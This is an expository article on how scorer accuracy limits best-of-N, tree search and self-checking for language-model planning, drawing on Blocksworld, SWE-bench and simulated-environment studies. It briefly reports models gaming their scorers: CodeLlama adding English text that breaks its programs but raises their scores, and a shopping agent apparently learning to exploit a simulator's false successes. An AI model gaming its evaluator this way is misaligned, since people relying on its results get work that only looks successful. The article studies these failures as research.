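Many plans either succeed or fail, and many scorers only accept or reject them. Suppose 20% of a model's plans are good, and the scorer accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, it accepts 18 good ones and 24 bad ones, so 18/42 = 43% of the accepted plans are good, more than twice the original rate. Sampling more plans doesn't raise this figure, because it adds good and bad plans to the accepted set in the same proportion.

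Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a good plan when the program draws N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the share of candidates that are both good and accepted (0.18), and s is the share accepted (0.42). The success rate is 18% with one candidate, 40% with five and 43% with ten. With ten candidates, there is an 89% chance that at least one is good, but a good one is chosen in only about half of those cases.

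With a single candidate, the scorer lowers success from 20% to 18% because it sometimes rejects the only plan. Iyengar found a larger loss in data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had made only one attempt, rejecting any code change that a language model rated below 0.5 cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The odds that an accepted plan is good are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 1/4 × 90/30 = 3/4, which gives the ceiling of 43%. Accepting every good plan would raise the ceiling only to 45%. Halving the acceptance of bad plans, from 30% to 15%, would raise it to 60%. To reach 90%, the scorer could accept no more than 2.5% of bad plans.

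The share of plans that are good before scoring matters just as much. If only 2% of the plans for a harder task are good, only 6% of the plans that the same scorer accepts will be good. A plan accepted after many rejections is therefore suspect, because the rejections suggest that the task is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found a higher share of false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

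Submitting a bad plan may also be worse than submitting none. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then checked it with a longer hidden set. They gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the compute used, and it could be zero for weak models facing a high penalty for wrong programs. In the worked example, if a good plan has a payoff of 1 and a bad one has a payoff of −1, acting on an accepted plan has an expected payoff of 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, which is worse than the zero payoff from not acting.

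Stroebl and colleagues also found that a program that passed the short tests was more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. Yet Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. A scorer's error rates therefore need to be measured again whenever the proposer changes.

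### Errors at the top of the scale

If ties count as half correct, the accept-or-reject scorer in the example has a pairwise accuracy of 80%. A scorer with the same accuracy but graded scores can choose good plans much more often. Suppose its scores for good and bad plans follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.19 standard deviations apart, which also gives 80% accuracy. If 20% of plans are good and ties are broken at random, the success rates are as follows.

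| Candidates | Accept-or-reject scorer | Graded scorer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 10 | 43% | 55% | 89% |
| 100 | 43% | 82% | almost 100% |

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give a proof that explains why the columns agree at first and then differ. With two candidates and a share p of good plans, the chance of choosing a good plan is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, so the scorer's pairwise accuracy, A, is its only property that matters. With more candidates, the chance depends on the whole ROC curve, which plots the share of good plans accepted against the share of bad plans accepted as the threshold moves. In a very large pool, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so high that almost no plans pass. There, the accept-or-reject scorer can't rank the plans it accepts, while the graded scorer becomes more reliable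 as the score rises.

A scorer's results with a few candidates may be a poor predictor of its results with many. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Dorner and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter scorer and a 32-billion-parameter scorer gave the same results with few samples, but different results as the number of samples grew.

Large pools can even make the choice worse. A scorer with 98% pairwise accuracy might rank good plans above 98% of bad ones but give its highest score to the other 2%, perhaps because they use a shortcut that the environment doesn't allow. If 20% of plans are good, the top-scoring plan succeeds 76% of the time in a pool of ten, 20% in a pool of a hundred, which is no better than a random choice, and 4% in a pool of 200. Success falls because a single overrated plan outscores every good plan, and a large pool almost always contains one. For plans that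 either work or fail, Dorner and colleagues prove that more candidates can reduce success only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that somewhere on the scale, plans with a higher score are less likely to work than plans with a lower one.

The jointly normal model rules this out because, under it, a higher score always means higher expected quality. It also rules out heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If such errors are unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring plan in a large enough pool is usually one that received a very large error, and its expected quality falls back towards the average. Systematic errors can push its expected quality below the average.

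Real scorers make systematic errors. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from the mathematics set MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and selection did not improve. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors were less alike, and taking nine judgments improved success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. Errors that the scorer shares with the model that wrote the plans are especially hard to remove by averaging.

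The simple formulas also treat every task as equally hard. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If that had been its chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of the problems. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Tree search and the 90% figure

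Best-of-N uses scores only once, but a tree search relies on them at every step, so one early error can lead it away from every good plan. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* begins by observing that seemingly harmless errors in a trained scorer can build up to catastrophic failure in this way. If a search needs five right choices in a row and can't go back, it succeeds 59% of the time when each choice has a 90% chance of being right, and 33% of the time when each has an 80% chance.

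In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how accurate a scorer has to be for tree search or iterative correction to be worth using. They divided an agent into a generator that writes plans, a discriminator that scores them, and a planning method that acts on the scores. The plans were short programs written by CodeLlama-13B. It wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and Python programs for 500 problems from GSM8K.

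To control accuracy, the experiments used a simulated discriminator that had access to the right answers. It computed a program's true score s, between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. For programs that are simply right or wrong, τ equals the discriminator's pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as half.

Re-ranking, their name for best-of-N, improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction was mostly indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1. Chen and colleagues concluded that tree search and iterative correction need at least 90% accuracy to improve clearly on re-ranking, which fits their results for tree search better than those for iterative correction. Even with a perfect discriminator, the gains over re-ranking were moderate.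 On Spider, re-ranking got 71.0% of queries right, iterative correction 76.0% and tree search 76.2%. On GSM8K, the differences were not statistically significant.

On the SQL tasks, re-ranking needed a scorer with at least about 80% accuracy to beat greedy generation, in which the model writes a single plan by choosing the most probable token at each position. Under the jointly normal model, any accuracy above 50% should improve on a random sample. But CodeLlama's greedy queries were better than its random samples, so a scorer had to make up that difference before re-ranking could beat greedy generation.

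The 90% figure also depends on how the simulation modeled errors. When the discriminator misjudged a worthless program, it gave the program a perfect score, and the tree search rated each step by the best score among its completions. If a step has five completions, all worthless, the chance that at least one mistakenly gets a perfect score is 41% at τ = 0.9 and 67% at τ = 0.8. Tree search might work with a less accurate scorer if the scorer's errors were smaller.

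Results were less favourable with real language models as discriminators. GPT-4-Turbo had a pairwise accuracy of about 76% on both SQL datasets and 94% on GSM8K, but it was too expensive for the full experiments. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo had 67% on Spider, which rose to 90% when the system rejected queries that would not run and showed the model the results of the others. Even then, tree search got 66.0% of the Spider queries right, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. One likely reason is that the 90% was measured on a fixed set of queries, while tree search keeps producing new ones that the scorer can misjudge.

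When CodeLlama-13B used iterative correction to revise and score its own mathematics programs, accuracy fell to 10.2%, from 39.4% for greedy generation. The model often copied the program it was asked to fix and added an explanation in ordinary English. The explanation stopped the program from running as Python, but raised its score because it shared words with the problem. Adding a check that programs would run raised accuracy to 42.2%.

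Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower, or more. With CodeLlama-13B as the discriminator on Bird, re-ranking took 17 seconds per question, iterative correction took 76 and tree search took 296. Re-ranking could use the extra time to draw many more candidates, and increasing the number of candidates from five to fifty raises E(N) from 1.16 to 2.25.

### Later tests of the threshold

Later experiments with newer models support the idea that tree search needs a better scorer, but they don't establish a single accuracy threshold. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model for mathematics. Across 23 sets of problems, choosing the highest-scoring of eight complete solutions gave the right answer 72.7% of the time, and a perfect scorer would have reached 79.8%. The most accurate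 tree search reached 71.9% while generating considerably more text. A search that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution reached only 46.0%.

The scores were least reliable in the earlier steps of a solution, where a tree search depends on them most. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues tested one model with one scorer and did not vary the scorer's accuracy, so their results don't show how accurate it would need to be to improve the choice of plan.

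By contrast, results in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) suggest that a search designed to leave a mistaken path can tolerate a weaker scorer. The paper's tree search drops a group of similar beginnings once it has explored them enough, which forces it to try different plans. Replacing a specialised process reward model with the language model's own scores substantially lowered the results of every method compared, but this tree search still had the best average, coming first on three of four tasks and second on the other.

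The task matters too, as the success of tree search on the Game of 24 suggested. In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks where the final result can be checked reliably, such as mathematics and programming. Studies of these tasks routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy generation.

The figures above 90% reported for some recent models aren't always comparable with pairwise accuracy. *FineVerify* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5-mini chose a correct answer 90.7% of the time on web search tasks when at least one candidate was correct. If four of five candidates are correct, a random choice scores 80% on this measure but only 50% on pairwise accuracy.

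## Can a language model check its own plan when it is told the rules?

Puzzles with written rules are the easiest test of direct scoring. If the locked-door instructions had included the carrying rule, a model could have found the fault in the impossible plan by reading carefully. Researchers write such puzzles in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that lists every action with its preconditions and effects. A program can then check any plan with certainty, so we know whether the model judged it correctly. The test therefore measures only whether the model applies the rules in its prompt.

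### Three steps in Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, the most popular of these puzzles, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, holding one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, or unstack it again. The rule for stacking block X on block Y is:

- Preconditions: the hand holds X, and Y is clear (nothing is on top of it).
- Effects: X is on Y, X is clear and the hand is empty. Y is no longer clear, and the hand no longer holds X.

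Suppose the hand holds block A, while blocks B and C are on the table with nothing on top of them. The goal is to have B on C, and a model proposes a three-step plan.

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stack A on C | Hand holds A: yes. C is clear: yes. | A is on C, the hand is empty, C is not clear |
| Pick up B | B is clear: yes. B is on the table: yes. Hand is empty: yes. | The hand holds B, A is still on C |
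| Stack B on C | Hand holds B: yes. C is clear: no. | None, because the plan fails here |

Each step looks sensible by itself, and the last one matches the goal. To find the fault, a checker must remember at step three what step one did to C. If the hand had put A on the table instead, C would still be clear and the plan would be valid. Keeping the state up to date is much harder than looking up a precondition, and longer plans give more chances to lose track of it.

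### GPT-4 as planner and checker

The best-known negative results come from a group at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems described in ordinary English. In a second prompt, they gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and asked whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, they sent its criticism back to the planner for another try, for up to 15 rounds.

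GPT-4 solved 40 of the problems in a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when its plans were checked by VAL, a program that tests plans against the PDDL rules.

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 final plans correctly. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false positive rate of 84%. This rate overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans. The loop ended as soon as it accepted a plan, so the final plans leave out most of the invalid plans it rejected, which were sent back for revision. The loop produced an average of 3.48 plans per problem, so GPT-4 must have rejected about 256 plans in total. If nearly all of those were invalid, it accepted only about 13% of the invalid plans it checked.

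A later paper from the same group, by Stechly and colleagues (final version 2025), supports the lower figure. It incorporates the early Blocksworld results and adds a test on 500 plans, in which GPT-4 accepted 19% of the bad plans and rejected 15% of the good ones. (The paper gives the overall accuracy as 71.8%, but its error counts imply 82.4%.) If 40% of plans are good and all problems are equally hard, about 75% of the plans accepted by a checker with these error rates should be good. In the 2023 loop, only 54 of the 92 accepted plans were good, or 59%. Hard problems probably account for much of the shortfall, because the planner keeps writing bad plans for them until the checker accepts one.

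Stechly and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement with VAL came from its feedback. They gave GPT-4 each problem up to 15 times without feedback and kept the first plan that VAL accepted. This solved 68% of the problems, and allowing 25 tries solved 72%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several tries and a reliable judge. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that the content of the feedback matters little.

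Mystery Blocksworld replaces the puzzle's usual names with unrelated words, so that an action called "succumb" might require a condition called "pain". The logic stays the same, so the change doesn't affect a program like VAL. GPT-4 solved 4% of these problems with one attempt and none when it checked its own plans. It now erred mostly by rejecting good plans instead of accepting bad ones. It rejected 100 of 103 good plans and accepted only 2 of 397 bad ones. Its accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

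### Making the model write down every state

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results with a similar loop in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Their main model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is given the PDDL rules, 16 solved examples and the problem, and writes a plan. The same model then checks the plan under a separate prompt. If it approves the plan, the loop ends. Otherwise, the plan and the criticism are added to the planning prompt and the model writes a new plan, for up to ten rounds of correction. VAL scores the final plan but is not used in the loop.

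The main difference is in the checking prompt. It contains the PDDL rules and instructs the model to do three things for every action in the plan:

1. Copy out the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Verify whether each one holds.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

The prompt requires the model to work through every step and end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. In effect, the model fills in the Blocksworld table above, writing down each new state so that it can refer back to it later.

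One of the published examples has five blocks. The model's first plan stacks block 3 on block 2 at step six, then tries to pick up block 2 at step nine. The check catches this because the record shows that block 2 is no longer clear. Two more plans fail for similar reasons before the model approves one with eight steps. That plan is valid, but it ends by needlessly lifting block 1 off block 4 and putting it back. The written record also contains an error, listing block 3 at one point as both clear and not clear.

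The table shows how many problems Gemini 1.5 Pro solved with one attempt, with self-checking, and with VAL as a perfect checker in the same loop. Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve rooms and keys, much like the locked-door example. The last column shows the share of the gap recovered, calculated with the earlier formula but with one attempt in place of random choice.

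| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-checking | Perfect checker | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
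| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Taking a majority vote of five separate checks raised the first row to 89.3%, only about two points below the perfect checker.

Voting raised the result with disguised names to 37.8%. This was well below the result for ordinary Blocksworld, but the perfect checker did no better, because the planner rarely wrote a valid plan for any checker to find. Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have checked disguised plans about as well as ordinary ones, which GPT-4 could not do. Self-checking was weakest on the hard version of Mini-Grid, where it recovered less than a third of the available gain.

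As in the 2023 loop, false positives were the main error, and the model very rarely rejected a good plan. False positives do more harm in this kind of loop because it never rechecks a plan it has approved, whereas wrongly rejecting a plan only adds another round.

### Which part of the prompt did the work

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the checking prompt and tested each version of the prompt on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. First attempts solved 55% to 57% of the problems in every run.

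| Checking prompt | Solved | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Full prompt, eight worked checks | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| Full prompt, no worked checks (zero-shot) | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| The same without the PDDL rules | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without checking action by action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

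The last version still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and to reason in a chain of thought, but this barely helped. The model needed instructions on what to write at each step.

The number of calls suggests why. Without voting, each round takes one call to write a plan and one to check it, so the full zero-shot prompt went through about three plans per problem and the weakest prompt about 1.7. A lax checker approves bad plans, which ends the loop early.

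Bohnet and colleagues used a PDDL validator to choose worked checks with correct verdicts, which gave a little outside help to a method that is supposed to work without any. But the zero-shot prompt, which had no worked checks, did about as well.

Voting added about five points. Two votes did as well as five, probably because a tie counted as a rejection, so a plan passed only if both checks approved it. Some of the false positives must therefore vary from one check to the next, unlike errors that every check makes, which repeated judging can't remove.

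Removing the PDDL rules caused only a small loss, but Blocksworld is a textbook puzzle, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost certainly learned its rules in training. The model could still recall, for example, that a block must be clear before the hand lifts it. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would check plans in an environment whose rules appear in neither the prompt nor the training data.

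### Why the two sets of results conflict

Better models don't entirely explain the difference, although GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. Bohnet and colleagues showed this by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a planning prompt with one example and the checking templates from the Arizona State experiments, once in English and once in PDDL.

| Notation | Reasoning requested | One attempt | Self-checking |
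|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Yes | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | No | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With the old English prompts and no request to reason, the newer model gained nothing from checking itself and solved fewer problems on the first attempt than GPT-4 had. Switching to PDDL roughly doubled its first-attempt success, and when the prompt also asked for reasoning, self-checking raised its success rate by 26 points. PDDL may help because it states each precondition separately and in the same words every time, which makes preconditions easier to match against the current state and harder to overlook than in an English description.

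The benefit of the zero-shot checking prompt depended on the model. With it, GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% on the problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Neither group tried the new prompt on the original GPT-4, so we don't know how much a better prompt would have helped it in 2023. But GPT-4 had failed to check plans from English descriptions, without an instruction to write down each state, so many readers went too far when they concluded that language models can't check plans.

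### What newer models can do

All of the models in the DeepMind experiments date from 2024. The best later test of plan checking alone is in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025). Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues gave models plans in English from PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, and asked whether each was valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even at its low reasoning-effort setting.

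The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the bad plans and GPT-4o about 3%. GPT-4o's main fault was rejecting 32% of the good ones. Differences like these have a large effect on best-of-N with an accept-or-reject scorer. If 20% of a model's plans are good, about 98% of the plans accepted at GPT-5's error rates would be good, compared with about 53% at the rates Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4. If only 2% of the plans were good, GPT-5's figure would still be about 81%. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different plans. GPT-5 was also not judging its own plans, and a model may be more likely to miss errors it made itself.

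The plans were probably short too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Their own problems go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Given the PDDL rules and no tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems across eight puzzles, more than the 234 solved by the strongest conventional planning program in the comparison. Some of the valid plans had over 200 steps. This tests writing plans, but a model can hardly write 200 legal steps without tracking the state, which is the skill that checking requires.

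Disguising the names hinders language models much less than it used to. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure, so memory may have helped there. On the four puzzles it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the random names.

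Progress has been uneven across models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report success rates on disguised Blocksworld without tools of 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash but 33.3% for GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5-mini to judge the plans against reference answers, and when it judged the same set of plans three times, the measured success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points.

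The most sceptical recent evidence comes from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026), which described the rules of five puzzles in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. When models wrote a complete plan before acting, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems. Prompts that had the model critique and revise its draft, or search over alternatives, produced no improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

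The models did worse when they acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt. No combination solved more than 40% of the solvable problems, and adding a critic did not improve on a plain agent. The agents could use tools to look up the rules and the current state, but they acted far more often than they looked anything up. Most failed attempts ended when an agent took an action whose preconditions were not met. The step-by-step version was no harder in principle, because an agent could have fetched the rules, written a full plan and then carried it out.

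The experiment had only 40 solvable problems, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from self-checking, and its four models include the old and small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models. They do show that an agent with access to the rules may not consult them. This fits the ablation by Bohnet and colleagues, where most of the benefit came from making the model go through the rules action by action.

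*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on eight kinds of question about 13 PDDL puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, allowed to reason first, correctly answered 93.1% of the questions about validating a plan. It scored 76.2% on working out the state after an action and 39.2% on listing every action possible in a given state. Checking a plan doesn't require such a list, because the plan already names each action, and an error in the state does no harm if no later step depends on it. Checking a given plan therefore seems to be one of the easier parts of planning for this model, but the average validation score across models and settings was 46%.

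Some of the errors occurred even though the models' internal activations contained information about whether the answer was valid. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements.

Questions about what can still happen were harder. Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on which states are reachable and 6.9% on which actions can ever become possible. Larger models and longer reasoning improved these scores much less than the scores for applying rules step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly found that models recognised an unsolvable problem in fewer than 10% of attempts. Written rules may help a model much less with the partial plans that a tree search has to compare than with finished plans, because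 the model has to estimate whether any good path remains instead of following a single path.

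## What goes wrong when the scorer does not know the environment?

Gemini 1.5 Pro performed almost as well in Blocksworld when the checking prompt left out the rules, because it had learned them in training. Most environments where agents work have no standard version that a model could have learned. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that act for a particular user, whose files, accounts and settings were not in the model's training data. A scorer without this knowledge has to guess, and it can guess wrong in several ways.

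| Error | A plan the scorer would overrate | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an impossible action | Vacuum up the spill, in a kitchen with no vacuum cleaner | Favours plans that skip preparation |
| Predicting the wrong result | Move left from the leftmost column to reach the rightmost one | Noise if the guess varies, bias if it doesn't |
| Judging by how usual the plan sounds | Install only the packages that a project's configuration files list | Favours the ordinary plan |
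| Favouring a good-looking next step | Walk straight to the locked door, away from the key | Favours the short-sighted plan |
| Missing an irreversible step | Buy the shorts before choosing a size | Favours the risky shortcut |
| Scoring mediocre plans highly | A tidy code change that another function cancels out | None if all scores rise equally, ties if they reach the top of the scale |

The last column matters because repeated scoring can only reduce noise. One way to write a plan's score is

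score = V + b + ε

where V is the plan's true value, b is the error that the scorer makes every time it sees this plan (bias), and ε is the error that varies from one scoring to the next (noise). Averaging k independent scores divides the variance of ε by k and leaves b as it was. If b puts the wrong plan ahead, repetition makes the choice worse. Suppose a scorer prefers the impossible plan to the good one 60% of the time. A majority of nine independent comparisons will then prefer it 73% of the time.

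### Impossible actions

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that simulates the online shop WebShop by predicting each page and whether the purchase meets the request. One request was for a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood, under $20. An agent opened a children's protein shake, which the simulated page listed at $100 in packs of 8 and 16 fluid ounces. The agent clicked a "3.5 ounce" option that wasn't on the page, then bought the shake. The simulator marked the purchase as a success, but the real shop program rejected it.

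Models make similar mistakes when they write plans. In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) read 40 scripts that GPT-4o had written to set up software projects. One tried to install a package that doesn't exist, and three ran a command that conflicted with the starting system, such as installing a tool that was already there, even though GPT-4o's prompt described that system. Robot plans tend to omit necessary steps instead. In the plans that *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined, models left out an average of 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including preparatory steps and safety checks. These are mistakes in writing plans, not scoring them, but a scorer with the same gaps in its knowledge would have no basis for giving such plans lower scores.

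The classic attempt to deal with this error is SayCan, a robot system from Google described by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their language model, PaLM, could answer a request for help with a spill by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot had one or could use it. They therefore limited the robot to a list of skills, each with a short description ℓ, and had it choose the skill with the highest value of

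p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

where i is the instruction and s is the robot's current situation. The language model supplies the first factor, the probability that this skill is a sensible next step. The second factor, the probability that the skill will work, comes from a value estimator trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, and no sponge is in view. If the estimator gives them 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.025 and 0.27, and the robot goes looking for a sponge. It then adds that skill to the prompt and chooses again.

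On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value estimator and chose by language model probability alone, the figure fell to 67%. The biggest drop was on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. The share of correct plans there fell from 64% (seven plans) to 18% (two plans). On instructions that spelled out what to do, 93% of plans were correct with or without the estimator.

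This ablation is a little unfair to direct scoring as people would do it now. PaLM received the instruction and the previous skills but no picture or description of the kitchen, so the value estimator was the scorer's only source of information about the scene. A current model given a camera image would have some of that information. The estimator also judged one skill at a time and did not assess whether the whole plan would work. Its mistakes accounted for 35% of the system's errors.

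A scorer that has learned a rule but sometimes fails to apply it will accept impossible actions at random, whereas one that has never learned the rule will accept them every time. This consistent error favours the wrong plan, because skipping a necessary step makes a plan shorter. In the locked-door example, the impossible plan takes 19 steps and the good one takes 20.

### Wrong results of possible actions

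A scorer can also accept an action that is possible but be wrong about what it does. How much this matters depends on where the error occurs. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a task description and some recorded attempts, then write a program that simulates the environment. An ordinary planning program used that simulation to choose actions. Because they could compare the written program with the true rules in every situation, they could see exactly which errors did harm.

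In one environment, a gripper moves between three columns and stacks blocks. If it tries to move left from the leftmost column, it stays where it is. Some of the written programs moved it to the rightmost column instead. The recorded attempts never included a move against the edge, so both versions fitted the data. In the wrong version, one move left appears to replace two moves right, so the planner chooses it. The agent used a program with this error in 11 of 30 episodes and received no reward in any of them, although the program predicted 83% of transitions correctly. In the other 19 episodes, the agent did about as well as one using the true rules.

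An error of similar size did almost no harm in a grid with a wall of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward, but half of the written programs predicted that the agent could not enter it. Suppose each step multiplies the eventual reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, and the right move is worth γ^d. Stepping into the lava is actually worth 0. In the wrong program it wastes a step, so it is worth at most γ^(d+1). Both values are lower than γ^d, so the planner makes the same choice either way. An error in predicting results does harm only when it makes a bad action look like the best one. The wrong programs earned 0.457 on average and the exact ones 0.514.

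The shopping simulator shows the same thing on a larger scale. When Mao and colleagues replayed 512 simulated attempts in the real shop program, the options available to click differed from the simulated ones in 456 attempts, but the verdict of success or failure changed in only 11.

These errors are noise if the scorer guesses differently each time, as it might with an unlabelled button, and bias if it makes the same wrong assumption each time. A simulator written as a program, like the one with the gripper, will repeat its mistake every time it runs.

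*Verify2Act* (2026) gives a small example of how poor predictions affect a critic's verdicts. The system predicts the result of each robot plan, and a critic judges it. With a weaker prediction model, 38% of plans failed to pass within the allowed number of tries, and the robot ran them anyway. These unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones. Some failures came from the robot fumbling a correct plan, so the figures show that the critic's approval carried little information, but not that it favored worse plans.

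### Are imagined outcomes too good or too bad?

A false success is an imagined success that fails in the real environment, and a false failure is an imagined failure that succeeds there. Best-of-N suffers more from false successes because it selects the plans with the best imagined outcomes. Mao and colleagues measured both by having nine versions of a shopping agent each make 1,024 attempts in the simulator, then replaying the same actions in the real shop program.

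The simulator scored 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts incorrectly, depending on the version of the agent. Across all nine versions, there were 772 false successes and 166 false failures. The simulator was a language model trained to imitate WebShop, so a model without that training would probably do worse.

The imbalance grew as the agent trained inside the simulator. False successes rose from 37 after 30 rounds of training to 131 after 75 rounds, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The agent may have been learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Part of the rise may also have come from the agent achieving more imagined successes, since any of them could be false. Either way, a simulator's error rate on ordinary plans can be a poor guide to its error rate on plans that a search selected because the simulator scored them highly.

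Some simulator errors are systematic rather than random. On one task, the agent had to buy grey, medium-sized shorts with elastic closure and faux fur. All eight of its attempts succeeded in the simulator but failed in the real shop program.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the pattern reversed. Eight attempts at each of 320 games produced 45 false successes and 97 false failures. Mao and colleagues did not test the cause, but the way tasks end is a plausible one. A WebShop purchase counts only if every requested option is right, so a simulator that overlooks one missing option will count a bad purchase as a success. A household task depends on a series of actions working, and a simulator that loses track of an object may reject a step that the real environment allows. The agent's success rate could also matter, because only a real failure can become a false success. These results show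 that imagined outcomes are not always too optimistic, so correcting every score downwards would be a mistake.

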